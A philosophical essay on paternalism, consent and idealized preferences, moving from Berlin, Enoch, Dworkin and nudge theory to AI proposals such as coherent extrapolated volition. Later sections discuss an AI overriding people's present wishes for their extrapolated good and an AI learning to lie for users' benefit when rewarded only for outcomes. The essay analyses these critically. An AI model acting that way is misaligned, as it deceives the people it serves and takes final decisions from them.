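In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), first given as a lecture at Oxford in 1958, Isaiah Berlin distinguishes negative liberty, the absence of interference by other people, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. He argues that people who think of liberty as self-mastery tend to divide themselves into a rational self that should rule and a lower self that should obey, and then somebody else can claim to speak for the rational one. In some versions the "real" self is a church, a class or a state rather than a person.

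Berlin's logical claim is that the following argument is a bad one:

1. This man would choose the plan if he were wiser.
2. So his real self chooses it now.
3. So when we force it on him, we give him what he chooses.
4. So we aren't coercing him.

Something can be good for a person without his having chosen it. Berlin calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were something he is not with what he actually chooses. He is right, even if the idealized self has excellent judgment. Railton's formula may establish that clear fluids are good for Lonnie, but a friend who held Lonnie's nose and poured them down his throat would still be forcing him.

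Berlin accepts that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. He objects to the further claim that they haven't been coerced. If people think they have carried out their victim's own choice, they may not see that they have to justify what they did, as they would if they admitted to using force.

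By this standard, Mill slightly overstates his point about the bridge. The man wanted to walk forward and somebody stopped him. We can call that coercion and still think it was right. Berlin also rejects Mill's definition of liberty as being able to do what you wish, because a tyrant could then free his subjects by conditioning them to wish for less. By the same definition, we could free the would-be monk with our drug.

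Berlin also makes a historical claim, that the idea of positive liberty has lent itself to this abuse more easily than the idea of negative liberty. He concedes that negative liberty can be abused in the same way, since one could say that only a person's "real" self has a right to be left alone. To test his claim, we would need to compare oppressors who invoked a real self with the many rulers who have coerced people in the name of God or public order without mentioning one. If Berlin is right, we should be careful whom we allow to speak for an idealized self, but extrapolated preferences could still be evidence of what is good for a person.

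### Consent that nobody gave

Doctors who give an unconscious patient a transfusion can say that she would have agreed to it, without claiming that she has. Enoch tries to explain why what she would have agreed to should matter, given two objections. One is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it. If you are thirsty, it doesn't help that there would have been water under other conditions. The other objection is that the patient's reasons for agreeing, such as wanting to live and to see her family, are already reasons to treat her, so her imagined agreement seems to add nothing.

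Enoch answers the second objection with an analogy from chemistry. Several different physical structures might make a substance soluble in water, but to explain what the substance does in a living thing, we may need to know only that it dissolves. Similarly, the patient might have agreed because she feared death, loved her family or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor doesn't need to know which reason it was, as long as the patient would have agreed.

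He then compares her with two other unconscious patients who would have refused, a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids transfusions and a man who is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the frightened man, but he is unsure about the Christian Scientist, because she endorses her refusal and regards it as part of who she is, while the man would gladly be rid of his fear. Enoch decides that later gladness can't explain the difference, because her religion might forbid accepting the blood without making it bad to have survived. He also finds that the difference remains when he stipulates that neither patient would have refused if perfectly rational.

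This is awkward for anyone who wants to consult a fully idealized self. A perfectly rational version of this woman would have no such religion, yet Enoch thinks that giving her the blood would be an assault on who she is. The hypothetical consent he defends is what she would agree to if her deepest commitments stayed the same and only obstacles such as a coma or an unwelcome fear were removed. A doctor can therefore rely on it to follow her convictions, but not to substitute better ones.

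Enoch answers the first objection by distinguishing two reasons for wanting consent. Sometimes we care about *nonalienation*, which means that a person's life should fit her own deep commitments, and sometimes about *sovereignty*, which means that she should have the last say. Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation, but it can't replace sovereignty, which Enoch's daughter violates when she keeps the salt. If someone refuses sex, nothing they would have said in other circumstances makes it permissible. A dictator who ruled in line with everybody's deepest commitments would still deny them the last say. And your partner's decision to stay with you stands even if better information would have reversed it.

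So the defense works best for people who can't decide anything at the moment, and even then it needs care. Enoch cites Japa Pallikkathayil's example of an absent colleague who would happily lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. We could instead ask what the person's ideal advisor would want others to do to the person as things actually stand. Enoch thinks an ideal advisor would oppose sex that the actual person had refused, though he is less sure about other interference with the body. Similarly, your idealized self could want you to have an operation but not want anyone to perform it while you protested. Knowing that your idealized self wants the operation therefore isn't enough to show that it would permit others to force it on you.

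### Ulysses at the mast

Some people give real consent in advance. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he begs, they follow that order. They act against what he wants at that moment, but they don't have to guess what a wiser Ulysses would want, because he had already told them what to do if he begged.

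Some psychiatric patients make similar arrangements, often called Ulysses contracts. While well, a woman with bipolar disorder might ask her doctors to treat her during her next episode even if she refuses treatment then. Unlike the people invited to become vampires, she knows what she is agreeing to if she has already had several episodes.

Sovereignty seems to support both sides, since Ulysses had the right to order in the morning that he be kept tied up, and he is the same man when he asks to be released in the afternoon. The crew can reply that he had already used his right to decide what would happen in the afternoon, as people do whenever they make a binding agreement. But Mill held that nobody can bind himself by selling himself into slavery. We let people make their own choices partly because a voluntary choice is evidence that the result is at least bearable to them, and a slave's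 staying is no such evidence because he isn't free to leave. Ulysses, by contrast, gives up his freedom only until the ship has passed the Sirens.

Keeping a promise to ignore someone's later wishes can also be cruel. Suppose Bill, the lifelong atheist who wants a priest in his last minutes, had once told his nurses to keep priests out however much he begged. A nurse who followed that instruction would be doing what the crew did. Many of us would let the priest in anyway, because the visit would not endanger Bill and he has so little time left to be comforted.

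### Margo

Bill's change of mind lasts minutes, but Ronald Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* (1993) discusses a woman, Margo, whose change is permanent. She has Alzheimer's disease. She reads mysteries, though her place in the book jumps about, and she paints much the same picture again and again. A medical student who visited her thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagines that years earlier, when fully competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she ever developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, and antibiotics would probably cure it.

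Margo's more competent self is her actual past self, whereas in most of the cases so far the wiser self was imaginary or in the future. Dworkin argues that we should respect the decision she made then. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as the pleasure Margo takes in painting, from *critical interests*, which concern what a person thinks makes her life good as a whole. Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so her earlier view still stands. Dworkin grants that we might find it unforgivable to let such a contented woman die, but he says that treating her for that reason would violate her autonomy.

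Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that we should care about Margo as she is now. Many people don't think of their lives as a whole that a bad ending could spoil. Someone who signs an advance directive may know very little about living with dementia, and by the time she finds out, she can no longer revise her instructions. Dresser also takes seriously the view that severe dementia can leave a person with so little connection to her earlier self that the earlier self has no special authority over her.

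The earlier Margo was more competent and understood both her convictions and what the document would do, but she had no idea what it was like to be contented in the way Margo is now. We could try to extrapolate what the present Margo would want by imagining her with her memory and reasoning restored. She might be horrified at what she had become, or she might remember how pleasant it was and tear up the document. If equally good procedures led to both results, her extrapolated preference would be indeterminate.

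Margo also differs from Ulysses in a way that favors Dresser. Ulysses will soon agree with his crew again, but Margo will never regain the views that would lead her to approve of withholding the antibiotics. Dworkin can answer that people care about things they will never experience, such as what happens to their children after they die. This is a good reason to give the earlier Margo's wishes some weight, but a weaker reason to let them override the interests of a woman who enjoys her days and has never, in her present state, asked to die.

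### Better off, as judged by themselves

Governments and employers influence choices in much less dramatic ways. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever is at the front of the counter. Something has to go there, so she can't avoid influencing them. Thaler and Sunstein recommend arrangements that make people "better off, as judged by themselves".

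If she puts the fruit in front, she isn't strictly overriding anyone, because a customer who wants cake can still take it. *Misconceptions about nudges* defends nudges largely on this ground, and adds that many of them, such as calorie labels, help people make up their own minds. But Thaler and Sunstein's standard also depends on idealizing the person who chooses. They count a decision as bad if people wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

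Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call the attempt to reconstruct such preferences "preference purification". They think it treats each of us as a perfectly rational chooser inside a faulty psychological shell, and they doubt that this inner chooser exists. They imagine Joe, who takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front. SuperReasoner is like Joe but has unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better for him, he may still feel Joe's inclination toward whichever is in front, and he could follow it without making any error in reasoning. In that case, the director can't discover what Joe "really" prefers by asking what SuperReasoner would take.

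Infante and colleagues also discuss gambles. In the first of two choices, you can have $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many people take the certain money. In the second choice, you can have an 11 percent chance of $500,000 or a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, and many of the same people take the chance of $2.5 million. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, weights the value *u* of each prize by its probability. If winning nothing has a value of zero, the two choices imply that

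- 0.11 × *u*($500,000) > 0.10 × *u*($2.5 million)
- 0.10 × *u*($2.5 million) > 0.11 × *u*($500,000)

The statistician Leonard Savage made two inconsistent choices between gambles, then described the gambles to himself in another way and reversed the second choice. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they see no reason to think he had found the only correct answer. A different line of thought might have led him to reverse the first choice instead. They accept that a doctor acting for an unconscious patient may have to resolve inconsistencies of this kind, provided the doctor doesn't claim to have found preferences that the patient had all along.

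They allow that some mistakes are clear. When suppliers sell identical energy under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to choose the cheapest option, and it is safe to assume that they would rather pay less. As in Mill's bridge example, a helper would be serving a wish that the customers already have. It is much less clear that Joe already has such a wish about cake.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification, arguing that we can explain it by how preferences should fit together, without supposing an inner chooser who reasons. This removes the psychological objection but doesn't tell us which preference to change when several changes would restore consistency, as with the circle of holidays. *Banishing the inner econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* gives up purified preferences as the standard because people often construct their preferences when they face a choice.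 It defends nudges by a different standard.

*'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'* (Sunstein, 2017) concedes that the phrase in its title is ambiguous and separates three situations. Some people know what they want and need help getting it. Others have a problem with self-control, as Ulysses did. Still others would be content with whatever the nudge produced. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) reports Sunstein's example of Mary, who is automatically enrolled in a cheap, basic health plan and prefers it. If her employer had enrolled her in an expensive, comprehensive plan, she would have preferred that one.

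Robert Sugden (2018), in *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, accuses Thaler and Sunstein of switching between two readings of their standard. As *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019) summarizes his point, preferences that depend on the context can't be used to decide which context to adopt. Mary would approve of either plan, so her approval doesn't favor one over the other. For such cases, Sunstein suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people choose when they have to choose actively. Both suggestions are sensible, but the first makes the employer the judge of Mary's welfare, and the second relies on other people's judgment.

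Infante and colleagues deliberately leave open whether governments should be paternalistic, so their argument doesn't show that the director should move the fruit. She has to put something at the front. She can say that she chose the fruit because she thinks it is better for people, and that anyone who disagrees can reach past it for the cake, but she can't always claim that her customers really agree with her.

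### Leaving the last decision to the person

Most people welcome guidance much stronger than an apple placed where they will see it, as long as they make the final decision. *Uncomfortable Decisions* (Bloom and Paul, 2022) begins with a joke about a behavioral economist agonizing over a job offer. A friend reminds her that she teaches people how to decide, and tells her to list the advantages and disadvantages, weight them and add them up. "For God's sake," she shouts, "this is serious!"

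Bloom and Paul note that we willingly read hotel reviews, study survival rates before cancer treatment and ask new parents what having a child is like. But many of us don't want a coin, a computer program or even a wiser friend to make an important decision for us. They doubt the reason is that we think these methods are unreliable. Suppose a website chose books for you that you enjoyed and learned from more than the ones you chose yourself. If you cared only about results, you would let it choose every time, but many people wouldn't want to.

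Paul and Bloom agree that people are happier when they make their own decisions, but disagree about what else people want. Paul thinks we also want to imagine each possible life from the inside, and that a score for each option, however accurate, would leave us dissatisfied. Bloom thinks most people would be comfortable relying on the scores if they trusted them and still had the final choice. They present no new data on this and call for research. On either view, you could welcome a report of your extrapolated preference as advice but object to being ordered to follow it.

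Some evidence suggests that people apply the same standard to others. *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent* reports that ordinary people regard consent as valid when the person is capable of deciding, even if the decision is irrational or out of character. This doesn't prove that they are right, but it does mean that someone who overrides a capable adult for being irrational is using a stricter test than most people use, and probably stricter than they would accept for themselves.

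We can respect a person's decision even if we doubt how she came to it. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, treats consent as extremely important but often suspicious, and discusses adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to the options they have. A woman whose family never let her study may say she doesn't want to. We have good reason to wonder whether she would say the same if she had grown up elsewhere. But if we forced her into a classroom, we would be deciding for her, as her family did. We could instead offer her a place, pay the fees, let her visit, and then accept her answer.

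### Conditions the different sides could accept

Someone who trusts the idealized self, a soft paternalist and a defender of sovereignty could probably agree that others may act against your present preference when all of the following are true:

1. You are mistaken about a fact, or in a state such as delirium, and they can say what is wrong.
2. They are serving a wish that you already have and that matters more to you than the one they frustrate.
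3. They can't explain the problem to you in time.
4. They do no more than they need to, and they let you go ahead if you understand and still insist.
5. They admit that they are overriding you, and they are prepared to answer for it.

If you clearly consented beforehand, for a limited time and knowing what you would later say, your consent could replace the first and fourth conditions. The crew may then keep Ulysses tied up even though he insists on being released. The conditions let us seize the man at the unsafe bridge but not the would-be monk, because we would only be frustrating his present wishes. They let a friend snatch the milk from Lonnie for as long as it takes to tell him about dehydration, and require the friend to give it back if he still wants it. They don't settle what to do about Margo, because Dworkin and Dresser disagree about which of her wishes should count as hers.

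This position won't satisfy a hard paternalist, who will want to allow more interference when the harm is grave and the reason for risking it is trivial, or a strict defender of sovereignty, who may doubt that being wrong about a fact ever takes away your right to make the final decision.

The fourth condition also helps explain why doctors may not operate by force on a patient who refuses because he has misunderstood a medical fact. His case otherwise closely resembles the bridge case, since he would rather not be disabled and there is no time to correct him. But the man we pull back from the bridge can still cross after hearing our explanation, while the patient can't undo an operation once he understands his mistake. Doctors with the power to operate on anyone they thought confused would also sometimes use it on people who understood and disagreed. Respecting the patient's refusal still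 leaves him with a disability he would have chosen to avoid if he had understood.

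## Proposals for AI that acts on extrapolated wishes

Yudkowsky would defer to a friend who says "I still disagree," but he wouldn't apply this rule to a very powerful AI. Suppose we give Fred a genie that warns him his wish is dangerous but grants it anyway when he angrily tells it to follow orders. If the wish kills him, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving him the genie and shooting him.

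He therefore proposed in 2004 that the AI should act on the extrapolated wishes on which humanity would agree, rather than obey. He called this *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), using "volition" to mean what a person would want after extrapolation. He meant the system only as a starting point. It would work out what humanity would want instead of it, and might then replace itself with something quite different or shut down.

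### What the system would extrapolate

Yudkowsky defines CEV in a sentence he calls poetic, and then explains its clauses:

- *Knew more.* This is the correction that leads Fred to box B.
- *Thought faster.* You plan to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, you would prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.
- *Were more the people we wished we were.* Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so the system doesn't count it as his wish.
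- *Had grown up farther together.* The system imagines people developing in one another's company, not each alone in a padded cell.
- *Converges rather than diverges.* Where the future depends on choices humanity hasn't made yet, the system leaves the options open.
- *Cohere rather than interfere.* The system acts where people's extrapolated wishes support one another.
- *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated.* The system leaves out any desire that you wouldn't want it to take into account.
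- *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted.* The system can rewrite its own procedure.

Extrapolation removes Fred's plan because he already disapproves of hatred. It would presumably remove Harriet's malice too, since she wishes she didn't feel it. But a man who was proud of hating Steve might keep his wish, and then only other people's wishes would stop the system from acting on it.

### Why it acts only where wishes agree

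Yudkowsky didn't think the programmers had a special right to decide humanity's future, and he didn't want to give people a reason to fight over whose values the AI would have. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later online account of the proposal, compares such a fight to a disagreement between two scientists about the mass of an electron. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, and a figure in between would please neither. They could still agree to let the AI find the answer by sound scientific methods, especially before either knew the result.

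This works only if people accept the method. A commenter on the same page doubted this would happen, because people would disagree about whom to include. One person might want equal weight for everyone alive, a rich person might want people weighted by their current influence, and a parent of many children might want to count future generations.

For Yudkowsky, agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, not only on how many people share them. A weak, confused preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent. He gives no formula, but if we scored strength from 0 to 1, 60 people at 0.1 would total 6 and 10 people at 0.9 would total 9. Where people don't agree, the system should mostly leave things alone. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want the AI to protect them from being turned into paperclips, so it should do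 that. People have no common wish about pizza toppings, so it shouldn't interfere with those.

Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to increase agreement, because some disagreements rest on false beliefs and others on impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side in a feud hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. But he accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent, in which case he thought the project should fail openly rather than force an answer.

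People still disagree about how likely human values are to converge after reflection. In a discussion of the online post *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, one participant denied that they all would. Another thought that a Catholic and a utilitarian might agree once extrapolated, arguing that Catholicism is false and that a person can keep believing it only by avoiding certain true thoughts. Even if that is right, losing a false belief removes only the wishes that depended on it, so a former Catholic could still care more about loyalty than about pleasure.

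Yudkowsky proposed starting with a collective system rather than giving each person an AI that served that person's own extrapolated wishes. He argued that a collective system could later hand power to individuals, but individual systems could never go back and redesign the whole arrangement. He also worried that an AI that extrapolated only a six-month-old's mind might turn the infant into something other than an adult human, because a six-month-old has no wish to become one. He acknowledged that under a collective system, a minority who think certain rights should never depend on what others want could be outvoted.

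### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. If there is a 30 percent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your extrapolated preference about bananas has spread. This differs a little from indeterminacy, because a single procedure can produce spread if the outcome depends on chance or on facts nobody can compute. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If you wouldn't want a banana once you had one, but would complain bitterly if you didn't get one, your preference is muddled. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to your present self, and it also depends on how shaky the steps leading to the result are.

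In Fred's case the distance is short, because one sentence about where the diamond is would convince him. There is no spread, because every version of Fred who knew this would choose B. There is also no muddle, but there would be if Fred refused to consider that A might be empty, refused to say what should happen if it was, and would still be indignant to find it empty.

To illustrate long distance, Yudkowsky supposes that our remote future selves have an 80 percent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for a reason we can't begin to understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

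He drew a general rule from this. The system should steer humanity into a particular future only if there is wide agreement among extrapolated selves who aren't too distant. It should need less agreement to avoid a particular future, and the warning may come from much more distant selves. If spread and muddle are too great, the system should leave the question open, ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

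The rule is sensible where heeding the "no" keeps options open. If we save the cheesecakes and our future selves turn out not to care, we can still throw them away. The rule gives less protection to someone whose own plan is what extrapolated selves object to. The would-be monk's idealized self would rather build boats. The rule makes it hard for the system to push him into boatbuilding but easier for it to keep him out of the monastery, and he would experience that as interference too. He might still be protected because the system needs agreement across humanity, and most people's idealized selves may have no strong views about his vocation.

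Yudkowsky soon doubted that the rule belonged in the starting design. In a passage he added to the same essay, he worries that such rules would make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first attempt with something much better.

### When the present person objects

Your present decision has some weight in the extrapolation, but your future self may override it if that self would predictably be horrified by it, even though that self is further away. Yudkowsky expected this conflict to shrink as people became wiser and their choices came closer to what their idealized selves wanted, until they could simply vote.

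Under Yudkowsky's proposal, you could disagree with the system and still have to live with what it did. He said it would have no moral authority, and he wouldn't feel obliged to change his opinions to match it. He didn't want it to explain its reasoning, because people should work out their own philosophies instead of taking orders from an imaginary god. He hoped it would provide emergency first aid and set a few background rules that people could understand, without managing their lives.

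These limits would make overriding people's wishes rarer, but they are only hopes about what humanity would want. He also says that humanity would stay in charge of its own destiny. Berlin warned about this kind of description, because actual people might be protesting at the time.

### The last judge

Because the result might be terrible, Yudkowsky considered appointing a *last judge*, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and say only whether to go ahead. He wasn't sure the judge would be necessary. Judging would be difficult because even a good future would contain things that horrify us. If Americans in 1800 had seen the year 2000, some would have welcomed the end of slavery, but he thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge from 1800 might therefore have rejected the better world, and the actual Armstrong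 would have the same trouble judging his later selves.

Arbital describes the choice of whether to look at such a system's results as a trade-off. If the ancient Greeks had built one and looked, they might have rejected a future without glorious deaths in battle. But if they had refused on principle to look, a mistake in their design could have turned the world into paperclips.

Limiting the judge to one yes or no reduces the temptation to keep adjusting the result. Yudkowsky writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If the judge refuses, the programmers may try another design, but Yudkowsky would allow only about three tries. Choosing among three outcomes gives the programmers log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits and make it harder to claim that humanity had chosen the outcome.

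Arbital adds a safeguard in case most of humanity is selfish even after extrapolation and would happily let people create and enslave artificial beings. Extrapolated versions of the project's contributors would give a single yes or no to the result for all humanity. If they said no, the system would try again, leaving out the parts of anyone's extrapolated self that would use unchecked power with no concern for others. A second no from the contributors would shut the system down. This might protect the artificial beings, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

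In a note added to the page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection by Thomas Cederborg to one way of combining people's wishes. In this method, idealized selves bargain in a parliament, and if they fail to agree, one of them becomes dictator at random. Suppose 99 people in 100 would create a world worth +1 to everyone, and one would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. If bargaining fails, each of the 99 can expect

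0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

That is slightly worse than nothing, so the 99 would do better to give the one person all the resources in return for a promise not to hurt them. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out the random dictator. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't clever enough to build CEV. Arbital already recommends against trying CEV with the first advanced AI.

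### Actual wishes or extrapolated ones

In a forum argument about CEV, one participant insisted that an AI should serve the values people actually have. He saw no reason to call your extrapolated values your true values, since nobody holds them today. A defender of CEV gave the example of a man who wants a blue box because he thinks it contains a diamond, when it contains something that would kill him violently. The defender argued that the AI should withhold the box.

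The critic answered that a powerful AI could build another box, put a diamond in it and paint it blue. He later added that the man already wants to stay alive, so an AI that withheld the deadly box would be serving one of his actual wishes over another. This seems right, and it is why Mill could justify pulling the man back from the unsafe bridge. It is harder to decide what to do about values people don't have yet. The critic pointed out that an AI could be wrong about these, and that its own actions would affect which values people developed. He wanted the AI to choose which changes to encourage based on people's present values.

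Another participant offered an analogy in which you are about to leave Earth for thirty years, and an absurd bureaucracy gives you two ways to stock the ship with food. You can choose everything now, with no time to read about nutrition, or experts can choose it according to your body's needs without asking you. Your decision also applies to a hundred other people leaving on similar voyages. The participant argued that you should prefer the experts if they are more reliable, and that you have no reason to favor a method of deciding just because it happens in your own brain.

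The critic agreed to let the experts choose, but denied that this supported CEV. People who understood nutrition would mostly agree about what keeps a body healthy, he argued, but many of the choices CEV would make are about what to value. He preferred an AI that offered expert advice and let people decide for themselves wherever they could recover from a mistake. The other participant replied that people left to themselves can also get the wrong result.

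The voyage example is a good argument for trusting experts about means, because you already want to come home healthy and would probably get tired of whatever you chose in a hurry. You also consent, since you pick the experts. The hundred other travelers haven't consented, and some may care more about thirty years of good dinners than about their health, so choosing for them is closer to overriding their wishes.

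The defender answered the worry about overriding differently, arguing that people's extrapolated wishes would probably include a wish that nobody promote extrapolated values over conflicting actual ones, which the AI would then respect. Enoch's ideal advisor and Smith's ideal agents might say the same. But this protects you only if extrapolation produces that wish. The critic noted that many people today favor forcing their religion on others or keeping women and minorities subordinate. He suggested that anyone confident that idealized humanity would oppose interference should be just as willing to build a rule against it into the AI from the start. He also asked whether CEV's defenders expected to lose as many of their own values as they expected other people to lose.

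Yudkowsky had already declined to build in a list of rights. He guessed that humanity would add one later, but he expected to get at least three wrong if he wrote down ten himself. His preference for a quick "no" somewhat weakens his case against including rights, because a rule against overriding people would only stop the system from acting. But such a rule could also stop it from rescuing someone, as his worry about infants shows.

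The AI could also try to persuade people instead of overriding them. Hoang (2020), in *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*, proposes that algorithms such as video recommenders should learn to predict what wiser versions of us would want. Someone might prefer cat videos but wish they preferred mathematics videos. Hoang expects that our better selves would want some things we now find repellent, and asks how to persuade people of judgments they will eventually accept. Persuasion leaves the final decision with the person, but an algorithm designed to lead someone to a particular judgment might use whatever method worked. Armstrong's critics couldn't find a reliable way to separate argument from manipulation.

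### Limits that extrapolated wishes can't remove

A more recent proposal adds some limits that Yudkowsky left out. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should follow our aspirations and not our flaws. They want it to solve people's problems competently, but only within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those limits, it should adapt to people's different values. They object that CEV relies on what humanity would want for every decision, so an AI would tell a kindly lie if it concluded that idealized humanity approved.

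In Kazeev and Phan's examples, patients may follow a treatment more faithfully if somebody exaggerates how well it works, and the owner of a doomed business may abandon it sooner if an adviser leaves out the encouraging facts. An AI rewarded only for good outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good. Kazeev and Phan therefore don't let the AI weigh honesty against the benefits of a lie. It may choose what to emphasize and when to say it, as an honest doctor would, but it may not make things up.

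This protects people against one way of being overridden, and developers can test for it today without predicting what humanity would want. It doesn't rule out open paternalism. If the law allowed it, an AI could keep the would-be monk out of the monastery, truthfully tell him so, and stay within all three limits. Another part of the proposal protects him by using users' own goals to determine what counts as a competent answer. But Kazeev and Phan also want AI to learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences, which again requires extrapolation.

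Their defense of the limits is also weaker than it looks. They say that honesty and the other limits help people achieve almost any set of goals, but the patient in their own example does better with the lie. They also say that the limits express what people aspire to on reflection, but that makes the limits an extrapolated wish too, used to restrain the others. They reply to the charge that the limits are Western by saying that each has an outside standard, such as whether a claim is true, though they admit that the choice of standards still depends on a tradition.

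### Guidance that people ask for

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They discuss CEV as a forerunner but don't assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint, and they expect many people and institutions to keep pursuing different goals. This answers much of the worry about indeterminacy, because if nobody has to find the one right result of reflection, it matters less that good procedures give different results.

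They also try to avoid paternalism by distinguishing guidance users have agreed to from goals experts impose on them. You might ask an AI to help you live up to your own long-term aims, while your neighbor might want one that simply follows instructions. They compare the first arrangement to hiring a lawyer or doctor, whose judgment you rely on while still making the final choice yourself.

Under this arrangement Sharon could ask for help in thinking about her medication, and the AI couldn't give it to her against her will. It is less clear what the AI should do when a person's agreement conflicts with what she wants later. If you ask it on Monday to keep you from gambling and tell it on Friday to stop interfering, it has to decide whether to hold you to your earlier request, as Ulysses's crew did, or accept that you have changed your mind. People who never ask for guidance may still get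 some, because developers choose values when they train the system. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that who specifies those values and how users can meaningfully consent remain neglected questions.

### Living with disagreement

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the search for a common will altogether. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, they argue that CEV treats all moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding, too little thought or impulses our best selves would reject. They think societies contain deep disagreements that no amount of argument would remove, and hold together by managing conflict through institutions and practices such as courts, legislatures and shared norms. Each community has its own detailed morality, and people feel its local rules as strongly as the ones they share with everybody else.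 They conclude that an AI should learn what is appropriate in different settings, and that those who govern it should make sure people who lose a decision still have a place in society.

The criticism is partly unfair to Yudkowsky, who allowed that humanity might want nothing coherent and wanted the system to leave options open where wishes diverge. Leibo and colleagues also discuss his story about religious extremists who, while building an AI, ask what advice they would give an atheist building one. They take both sides to discover that they share a single extrapolated will. In the original, the two sides agree on a procedure, and the extremists accept it partly because they expect everyone to adopt their religion eventually. But this strengthens the criticism in another way, since an agreement that depends on each side expecting to win may not last once the result is known.

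Leibo and colleagues explain better than CEV does how people with different values can share an AI without first settling who is right. But their account does not solve the problem that made Yudkowsky look beyond present values, because a society can manage its conflicts peacefully and still be badly wrong. They concede this, noting that people once considered slavery appropriate. Norms also settle some conflicts between a person's present and extrapolated wishes. For example, doctors may not operate on a capable patient who refuses. An AI that had learned this rule would respect the refusal, but an AI that followed prevailing norms would also have accepted slavery when people considered it appropriate.
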